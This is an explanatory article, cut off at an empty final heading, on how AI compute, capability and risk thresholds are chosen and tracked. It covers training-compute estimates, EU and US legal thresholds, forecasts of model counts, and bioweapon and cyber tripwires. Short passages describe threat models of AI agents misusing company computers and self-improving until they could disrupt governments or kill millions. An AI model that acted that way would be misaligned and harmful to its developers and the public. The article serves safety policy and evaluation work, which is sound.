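# AI capability thresholds: how they are chosen and tracked, and what to change when one is crossed early

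## What does it mean to track AI by thresholds?

Tracking artificial intelligence (AI) by thresholds means naming a level of computing power, ability or risk in advance and watching for the first AI system to reach it. Forecasters use these thresholds to check their predictions, lawmakers to decide which companies a law covers, and AI companies to decide when they must add safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of thresholds that regulators used before applying the method to AI. The Federal Reserve supervises American banks with $250 billion or more in assets more closely than smaller ones, and the European Union places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

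A model is the program produced by training, a process in which computers adjust a very large set of numbers until the program performs well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

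A threshold is a level of compute, capability or risk, chosen in advance, whose crossing should inform or trigger a decision. A forecaster's median date for a crossing is the date they think it is equally likely to happen before or after. A group's median date is the middle of its members' answers. A crossing is early when a system reaches the threshold well before the forecasters' median date.

Tracking AI by thresholds drew unusual attention in November 2026, after researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Anthropic had already named a doubled pace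 as a threshold in its safety policy. Outsiders can check little of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### One number, three jobs

The simplest use of a threshold is to mark a point on a trend. A forecaster predicts when a model will first pass some level of compute or some benchmark score, and later compares the predicted date with the actual one. The level doesn't have to be important in itself, and nobody has to act when a model passes it, but it must mean the same thing from year to year.

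Lawmakers use thresholds for a different purpose, to decide whom a rule covers. Bommasani and colleagues describe such a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The aim is to keep burdens proportionate. American labour law, for example, exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping. The right quantity depends on the lawmakers' goal. They can use employee numbers or revenue to protect start-ups, but if they fear misuse of a particular ability, they should use test results for it. Head count would be a poor way to identify influential models, because companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be small by the usual measures of business size, while a huge firm in another industry may only be trying AI out.

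A threshold can also trigger a response. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives an example of such a tripwire as part of what it calls an if-then commitment. The tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The primer imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Once a model has that ability, its developer may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop such a person from misusing it, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A tripwire has to be closely tied to the harm, because a false alarm can hold back a useful product and a missed one can lead to deaths.

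A threshold can serve one purpose well and another badly. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This threshold works for tracking a trend, because the unit means the same thing in any year. It also works tolerably as a first screen, because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. But it leaves out compute used after training, and some of what a model can do depends on how people run it then. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore accepts compute thresholds as a pre-screen but rejects them as a way to govern models already in use. A threshold used for screening also needs regular updates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of training compute for leading systems at about six months. At that rate, the largest training runs grow 64-fold in three years, and a fixed threshold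 that once picked out only a few leading models ends up far below the compute used to train the new leaders.

### Compute, capability and risk

Thresholds also differ in what they measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute, capability and risk thresholds, and assigns each its own function.

Compute thresholds are the easiest to measure but the least directly related to harm. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage, but neither relationship is reliable. Bommasani and colleagues add that models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, need vastly different amounts of compute, and that compute doesn't measure how widely a developer distributes the finished model. Koessler and colleagues argue that compute should serve only as an initial filter to identify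 models that warrant a closer look and some precautions, such as better security.

Capability is more closely tied to harm. A model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins, and testers can look for that ability directly once there is a model to test. The risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared, so a model can cross a capability threshold while the risk stays low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

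People ultimately care about risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries limit it directly. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A similar limit for AI might forbid a new system from raising the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. But nobody can yet estimate such a figure reliably, because there is little data on past AI incidents, the worst events are rare, and researchers poorly understand why the systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate.

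Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk limits and capability thresholds should be used together. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm, and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless safeguards were in place. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company uses for day-to-day decisions. The risk limit should inform the capability threshold but not determine it, at least until risk estimates improve. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely the harm was, which can make a threshold needlessly strict. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still find that emerging AI safety practices are often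 inconsistent with established risk management.

Not everyone accepts this division of labour. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that compute should trigger a pause in development, because capability tests cannot reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, whereas compute is an objective quantity on which regulators can act early. Regulators would then use capability tests to adjust the compute threshold over time. The point about unknown failures is a good one, but it does not make compute a better guide to harm, and a pause triggered by compute alone would also stop harmless models. The disagreement is over whether it is worse to stop a safe model or to let a dangerous one through.

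### Why fix the level beforehand?

Safeguards take time to build, and people rarely agree on how soon they will be needed. If they name a capability level in advance, they can agree on what to do when a model nears it without agreeing on when that will happen. The Carnegie Endowment primer presents such tripwires as a compromise between people who expect a dangerous ability very soon and people who doubt it will ever come. The first group gets a promise of protection, while the doubters have to accept little more than testing, because nothing else happens until a model approaches the threshold. A known threshold also helps a company's staff plan. Anthropic says it had to hire heavily in security and related teams to have a reasonable chance of readying its next tier of safeguards in time.

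Tying protections to thresholds also avoids imposing them too soon. Strong restrictions and security are burdensome, and they bring no benefit when a model lacks the dangerous ability.

Once a company has a valuable new model, it has a strong incentive to judge the risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues count protection against such after-the-fact reasoning among the main advantages of setting a risk limit beforehand. The protection is only partial, because the same incentive can bias how the company measures the risk.

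The drawback of fixing a threshold early is that the people who choose it know less than they will later. The Carnegie Endowment primer warns that many current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to provide ways to update the number and even to replace the quantity it refers to. This conflicts with the wish to keep the threshold fixed, since a threshold that is easy to update is also easy to weaken. A revision arouses less suspicion if it is made while every system is still far below the threshold than if it is made the week after a system has passed it.

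### A sharp line through gradual change

The main worry about tracking AI by thresholds is that it imposes a sharp cutoff on risks that mostly grow gradually. A model just above a threshold is hardly different from one just below it, yet the rules treat them differently.

Anthropic's own threshold shows how awkward tracking can be. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI. By then, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor what happens inside its own AI development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's estimate,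 based on benchmark scores, that the growth rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Days earlier, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" it. These positions are close, but the difference may matter a great deal, because if Cotra is right, Anthropic's planned safeguards should already be in place.

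Designers can make thresholds less rigid in several ways. They can add a safety margin, so that the warning comes when a dangerous ability is near, before it is plainly present. They can set two thresholds instead of one. British nuclear regulators, for example, regard a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Under the usual two-threshold scheme, operators in between must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Designers can also move the threshold as the field advances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes covering any general-purpose system that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. A moving threshold does not go out of date as a fixed number does, but the number of systems it covers changes with the pace of progress, and it does not show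 whether the best systems have become dangerous.

### What "early" is measured against

A threshold is crossed early only relative to a forecast made before the crossing, and that forecast must include a date and probabilities. A median date alone doesn't show how surprising an early crossing is. If the median was 2030 but forecasters gave 2027 a 25% chance, a crossing in 2027 would be early but not very surprising. If they gave 2027 a 1% chance and the crossing happened then, some of their assumptions about AI progress were probably wrong.

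Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR's findings imply a pace of progress 1.7 times the historical rate through the help of AI alone. Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts from their own model. Even the most aggressive version, by their colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up at least that large in November 2026. If METR is right, the crossing was early even by the standard of people who already expected fast progress.

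The same authors also write that the speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their earlier scenario. That comparison is weaker because a scenario describes one dated sequence of events rather than assigning probabilities to many possible dates. Moving a forecast earlier also doesn't mean that a threshold has been crossed early. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that, before 2029, some company would have AI researchers that it would prefer to the best human researchers working without AI. He and his co-authors now think 2027 is likely, but no system has reached that level.

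The choice of forecaster also matters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz says that METR's result did not surprise him. That may well be true, but he said so afterwards, so readers cannot score it against the result as they can Greenblatt's range and Kokotajlo's 4 percent.

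## How is a compute threshold chosen?

A compute threshold must be a number that a developer can calculate and a regulator can check. Lawmakers have so far set thresholds near or just above the training compute of the largest models at the time. These thresholds are easy to explain, but the group of models they cover changes as computing gets cheaper.

### Estimating training compute

Analysts estimate training compute either by counting operations or by working back from the hardware. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues summarise both methods. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, uses them for a public database that it says covers more than 3,700 models.

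Counting operations requires two figures. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The other is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes during training. For each token, the computers perform roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation again, which brings the total to six operations per parameter per token:

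Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published the details. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, so analysts count only the active ones. The formula also leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for Llama 3.1 405B on what appears to be a sequence of 8,192 tokens, which would be about 9 percent more per token than the formula gives.

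The hardware method multiplies chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in the number format used here. Utilisation was around 40 percent in the main phase of training. Converting hours to seconds and multiplying these figures gives about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16 percent above the first estimate. With the 30 percent utilisation that Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming for language models, the estimate falls to 3.3 × 10^25. All three estimates are far enough above 10^25 to show that the model exceeds that threshold.

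A compute figure also depends on what analysts include. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts the operations needed to train the final version of a system. This excludes experiments and abandoned runs, although a company may spend a great deal on them.

Many leading developers publish neither token counts nor chip-hours, so Epoch AI infers the compute used for some of their models from benchmark scores. It takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve relating compute to the score on each benchmark, and reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. When Epoch tested the method by withholding the true figures for several models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold.

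### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. When negotiators agreed on the text in December 2023, the models above this threshold were the strongest on the market. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as the first model trained at that scale, with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

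President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, above any model then publicly known, to give the government notice of the next generation of models while leaving existing ones alone. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, which suggests that the drafters thought the danger depended on the type of training data as well as the amount of compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that used 10^26 operations to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Trump administration abandoned that rule too.

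State laws still use this figure. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. The version that legislators passed in 2025 also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's revenue test. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, from the American think tank Third Way, points out that the federal government does not regulate the development of such models, so these state laws matter most for American developers.

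Both figures seem to be markers of size, with 10^25 marking the leading models of 2023 and 10^26 marking their successors. Neither appears to come from a calculation of how much compute makes a model dangerous.

The first known crossing of 10^26 did not come early. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) calculated in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that the top models would pass it during 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. The first model in Epoch's data estimated to exceed it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, though a company may have crossed it earlier without saying so.

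### How many models are above each threshold?

The latest detailed public count, by Epoch, is already old because it stops in mid-2025. It lists 33 publicly disclosed models with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that Epoch believes are below the threshold but cannot rule out. Epoch labels only nine of the 33 estimates "high-precision", and ten are speculative. For OpenAI's o1 and o3, for instance, Epoch has no figure and reasons from the company's resources and the probable size of the underlying model.

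Far fewer models are known to exceed 10^26. The list has Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Epoch reports that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached roughly 3 × 10^27 by September 2026. Public information doesn't show whether companies have trained larger models without revealing the compute or the largest runs have grown more slowly than the trend.

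In 2025, two groups forecast how quickly the number of AI models above compute thresholds would rise. Kumar and Manning started with the total compute likely to go into training AI models each year, divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past, and counted the models above each threshold. They expect the number of new models above a fixed threshold to rise every year.

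Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run. It projects spending on that run, the computing power a dollar buys, and the length of training. It combines these projections with the expected number of models a year and the historical spread of model sizes relative to the largest, then draws simulated models from the result. In the median scenario, the largest computing cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. Spending levels off at $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reaches $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

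| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, 90% interval | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning, 90% interval | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI, median | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 |
| Epoch AI, median | 10^26 | Start of 2028 | 80 |
| Epoch AI, median | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 |
| Epoch AI, conservative to aggressive | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 61–528 |

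At the end of 2028, Epoch's median path would be near the top of Kumar and Manning's interval for 10^26. The comparison is rough because Epoch counts only notable models, such as those that set a record or attract many users. It also counts all models built on the same large training run as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which shares its base, count once. A regulator who counted each version separately would find more models.

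The forecast for 10^25 looks reasonable so far. Developers announced about two such models a month during 2024. If they only kept that pace from June 2025, the total would reach about 117 by the end of 2028, inside Kumar and Manning's interval but near the bottom. The forecasts for 10^26 are harder to judge. Epoch's median forecast was ten models by the start of 2026, and three appear in the public estimates above. But several of the strongest models on Epoch's list have no compute estimate, so the shortfall may be due more to secrecy than to a lack of large models.

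### Fixed and moving thresholds

A rule with a fixed compute threshold covers more developers every year. Epoch's median projection is that the computing power a dollar buys will grow by a factor of about 1.3 each year. At that rate, a training run of a given size would cost about a quarter as much after five years. Many more companies could then afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, which cost tens of millions of dollars in 2025.

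The number of models above a fixed threshold can grow quickly. By April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and found another 86 that might be. By May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 that were likely above it. Better searching may explain part of the increase. A regulator who had chosen 10^23 FLOP to watch a few leading companies would by then have covered a large part of the industry.

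A moving threshold rises with the largest training run, which keeps the focus on the leading models. One version covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year would meet this definition from 2025 to 2028. If Grok 4 is the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it.

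The range of 14 to 16 understates the uncertainty. It shows how the median forecast varies from year to year and is not a 90 percent interval, so it is not directly comparable with 103–306. The stability also follows partly from the method. If the spread of model sizes relative to the largest stays as it was in the past, the number near the top can hardly change. Epoch allowed that spread to vary, and for 2030 alone its scenarios have between 3 and 56 notable models above a tenth of the largest run, with a median of 11. A moving threshold keeps the number of covered models steady only if competition among the leading developers stays about as close as it has been.

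A threshold based on rank removes this uncertainty. Epoch has used one to define "frontier model". In September 2025 the term covered models in the top ten by training compute at release, and a later definition narrowed this to the top five. But a company planning a training run cannot know its rank without knowing what its competitors are doing. Any threshold tied to the largest run has the same problem, because outsiders cannot calculate it if that run is secret. Also, if one company trains a far larger model than anyone else, the rule no longer covers its competitors, even though their models are no safer than before.

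Whether a fixed or moving threshold is better depends on what lawmakers want to find. A moving threshold suits rules about the leading developers, such as a duty to tell the government what the newest models can do, but it works badly for rules about a specific danger. If 10^26 FLOP were enough to train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, that model would be just as dangerous after the largest run had grown to 10^28. Forecasters are better off with a fixed threshold because they need a figure that keeps its meaning from year to year.

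### Where compute is a poor guide

Better training methods weaken the link between compute and ability. Estimates suggest that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, matching the original GPT-4 after three years would take between 1.4 × 10^23 and 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Even at the slowest rate, a model matching GPT-4 would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

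As methods improve, models can reach the same ability with less compute, so a threshold meant to cover a particular ability would have to come down. The usual advice is instead to raise thresholds, and Rahman and colleagues wrote that this may be necessary to keep them focused on the most advanced models. Lowering a threshold would bring in many more harmless models, so regulators who care about a particular ability would do better to test for it.

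Compute remains more informative for models from the same period, since their developers have access to broadly similar methods. For example, Epoch declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores because the model was newer than the ones used for comparison, and better methods would have made its compute look larger than it was.

A harder problem is that developers can now improve models without a larger initial training run. After pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, developers train it further, often by rewarding correct answers. They can also let the finished model compute for longer before it responds. In 2025, Epoch's analysts concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's earlier and less capable model, because OpenAI got better returns from further training on a smaller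 model. Epoch's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If both findings are right, GPT-5 was below 10^26 FLOP, and California's definition of a frontier model would not have covered OpenAI's most important release of the year.

GPT-5 may have been an exception. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI publication Transformer, says the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 added to doubts about larger pre-training runs, but argues that the race to scale up is not over. Lawmakers can also address part of the problem by counting all training compute, as California does by including later fine-tuning, but this leaves out the compute used when people run the model. Epoch AI's publication list, *Our latest work*, includes a November 2026 finding that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.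 If companies use much of that capacity to get better results from existing models, a training compute threshold will miss a growing part of what AI can do.

Secrecy about training compute is a serious obstacle for forecasters but a smaller one for regulators. An outsider may be unable to tell whether a closed model used 8 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the developer can calculate the figure from its records, and a law can require the developer to report it. Regulators could then compare the report with the chip-hours in the company's accounts. A company whose model is close to the threshold still has an incentive to choose a favourable way of counting, so the rules need to specify which training stages count and how to treat models built on earlier ones.

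Compute can still serve as a first filter, but it can miss a model as strong as GPT-5, so regulators also need a way to bring in models below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission has the power to designate such models.

### Firms, spending and users

Lawmakers could instead decide which companies to cover and apply the rule to everything those companies do. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports examining whole organisations because risk also depends on a company's security, hardware and decision-making. A model can cause harm inside the company that built it even if no customer ever uses it. Covering the whole company would also remove the incentive to keep a model just below the threshold. But a small company with one dangerous model could escape the rule, which is a reason to keep a compute or capability test alongside the company-size test.

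Spending is one way to identify such companies. A spending threshold also goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold. *Data on AI Models* estimates that the cost of training the largest models grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the compute used to train leading language models by a factor of about five. At those rates, the cost of the largest runs rises tenfold in a little over two and a half years, and their compute does so in less than a year and a half. But costs depend on the prices a company can negotiate and on how it accounts for chips it already owns. A developer that finds a cheap way to train a powerful model would also avoid the rule.

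User numbers are a better measure when the worry is wide exposure, for example to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Bommasani and colleagues name them as a measure of a model's effects in the world. But lawmakers can apply them only after release, which is too late if the main danger is that someone steals the model or it misbehaves during internal use.

That limitation matters for the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, which came largely from the company's own use of AI in its research and would not show up in a count of outside users or the size of a single training run. Total computing capacity is a somewhat better indicator, and outsiders can estimate it even when a company keeps its training details secret. For OpenAI, Epoch AI starts from the electric power capacity the company has disclosed for its data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents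 estimates for five leading developers, covering research, training and the running of finished models. According to Epoch, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A company that spends this much deserves scrutiny, but the total includes the cost of serving customers, so a regulator would still have to ask how much of the compute goes into building the next model.

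## How is a capability threshold chosen?

Analysts choose a capability threshold in five steps, starting from a harm they fear. They describe how the harm could happen, work out what an attacker lacks that an AI model could supply, and describe the ability a model would need to supply it. Then they find a test that can stand in for that ability and pick the score at which somebody has to act. Any of these steps can go wrong, and a precise score doesn't correct an earlier mistake.

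### From a feared harm to a test score

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) starts with the threat that an AI model could help a novice make a biological weapon and works toward a test for it. Karnofsky also wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

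Choosing a threshold starts with a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, how they would do it and how much damage would follow. Here the attacker is the educated non-expert from that primer. Karnofsky considers trillions of dollars in damage plausible because COVID-19 cost the world economy that much.

Analysts then ask what stops such a person today. Karnofsky thinks people with the right expertise could make some of these weapons on a modest budget, without materials that are particularly hard to get. Few people have that expertise, and very few of those would want to use it this way. The would-be attacker therefore lacks expertise, which a model might supply by acting as an adviser. But if suppliers of synthetic DNA screened their orders strictly enough, expertise alone might not be enough, and the same model would be less dangerous.

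Researchers can test whether novices are held back by a lack of expert advice without using any AI. They can let novices consult a human expert remotely during safe laboratory tasks and measure how much further the novices get than they would without help. If the expert hardly helps, a model that matches the expert probably won't help much either, and a threshold set at that level is in the wrong place.

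The missing ingredient determines which ability the threshold describes. This ability is essentially the tripwire from the primer, and Karnofsky specifies that the model must advise the novice as effectively as a human expert would.

Nobody can directly test whether a model would enable a novice to carry out a biological attack, because the experiment would involve making and releasing a weapon. The nearest safe substitute is to have novices attempt the hardest parts of the work with a harmless microbe, some with the model's help and others with only search engines and textbooks. Karnofsky calls this a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. Limit evals are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on cheaper tests, such as multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods or troubleshooting in virology. They choose tasks that a model must be able to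 do before it can do the dangerous one. Failing such a task is good evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability, but passing is much weaker evidence that the model has it, because answering questions about an experiment is easier than guiding a beginner through it.

Finally, the developer chooses a score. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leading ones, recommends publishing two levels for each danger. One is the developer's best estimate of how a dangerous model would score. The other is an early warning level, low enough that the developer can be confident that any model below it is safe in this respect. For its cheapest tests, the template sets the early warning level well below the scores of human experts and of the leading models of early 2024. If a model reaches that level, the developer must run more thorough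 tests on it.

The template's reference scores show how quickly an easy-to-run test can stop being useful. On a set of questions about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57 percent and its later o1-preview scored 73 percent. Once models score close to experts, the test can no longer show that they lack the dangerous ability, and the developer needs a harder test. If a model passes even the limit eval, no harder practical test remains, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability and act accordingly.

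### What makes a good tripwire?

Analysts could take many harms through these steps, but every threshold costs effort to test for and prepare for. Karnofsky proposes five criteria for choosing among them:

- The ability has a link to a plausible threat to society.
- The necessary safeguards are hard to build. If they are quick and cheap, developers can adopt them straight away and don't need a threshold.
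- The potential damage without those safeguards is very high. He looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a limit eval.
- The ability might emerge relatively soon.

The damage criterion excludes some harms that sound serious. A model that is very good at fraud could hurt many people at first. But banks would probably spend more on detecting fraud, perhaps using the same kind of AI, and could limit the damage before it became catastrophic.

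Six candidate capabilities came out of this process. The table gives each with the kind of demanding test that Karnofsky suggests for it.

| Capability | Demanding test |
|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt safe tasks of similar difficulty with the model's help |
| Raising moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts |
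| Making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective | Persuasion experts use the model to try to beat the best existing cost per changed mind |
| Raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of top intelligence services | Cyber specialists use the model to attempt very difficult attacks on consenting partners |
| Dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws | Researchers who look for such flaws measure how much faster they work with the model |
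| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | The model attempts real research tasks, and the developer watches for faster overall progress |

Karnofsky offers the list as a sketch, based on conversations with company teams, government institutes and outside experts, and on rough damage estimates that nobody had yet developed into an in-depth public report. He thinks the case for the two cyber thresholds is probably weaker than for some of the others. Past damage from cyberattacks is hard to measure, and defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws.

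### Two thresholds for automated AI research

The last capability in the table has two alternative definitions. The first is that AI can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost. The second is that AI dramatically speeds up progress compared with 2022–2024, by whatever means. Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace resembles the second definition.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop where 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government reached general agreement on a different pair of thresholds. A company crosses Threshold One when its productivity would fall more if it gave up AI agents in its software research than if it laid off half of its software engineers and researchers. Agents here are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

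AI agents cross Threshold Two if they can improve themselves or other AI systems until the improved systems could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They must be able to do this quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training, and with no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. Clymer and colleagues stress that agents may never cross this threshold.

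Each threshold has its own safeguards. Before Threshold One, developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse the company's computers. Before Threshold Two, they should be ready to tell their governments quickly about new catastrophic risks and to protect their software against theft by very well-resourced attackers.

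Threshold One is easy to understand but hard to observe, because testing it directly would require a company to lay off half its researchers. The workshop's suggested indicators include the amount of code that agents write, whether agents can do tasks that take people weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. These indicators can conflict. For example, agents might write most of a company's code while a shortage of computing power still holds back its research. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", which suits definitions this hard to measure. A company that wanted to make Threshold One binding would first have to decide which indicators count and at what level.

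### Finding abilities that give early warning

A dangerous ability usually depends on simpler ones, and developers can watch for those. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, proposes a systematic way to do this. It defines a precursor as a skill without which the dangerous action would be impossible. Analysts start from the danger, work back through the skills it requires, and group them into zones, from basic skills to those closest to unacceptable risk. Under the proposal, developers would tell government AI safety institutes about a precursor as soon as they found it, before releasing the model, and the institutes would alert one another. Companies could also attach safeguards to individual precursors, which would let them respond in more steps than a single threshold allows.

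Using a precursor assumes that the danger is impossible without it, which may be wrong. People learn skills in a fairly predictable order, but an AI model may not. It could lack an ability that human experts consider essential and reach the same result another way, in which case the precursor would give no warning.

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone suggest a way to choose warning signs that depend less on any single route to dangerous AI. They ask experts to map how capabilities depend on one another, then look for the ones that many paths pass through, which they call canaries after the birds that miners carried to detect bad air. Suppose experts identify three routes to dangerous AI, through cyberattacks, automated laboratories and AI research, and all three require a model to notice and correct its own mistakes during long tasks. That skill would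 be worth watching even if nobody knew which route AI would take. Karnofsky gives a similar reason for watching AI research. He expects it to be automated before most other kinds of research, so its automation could warn of wider abilities.

A canary covers more routes to danger than a precursor does, but it gives less information about which danger is approaching. A developer can use canaries to decide when to test more widely and precursors to decide which safeguards to prepare. Both methods rely on experts' beliefs about how abilities depend on one another, so analysts should revise their maps of these dependencies when models learn abilities in an unexpected order.

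### How large should the safety margin be?

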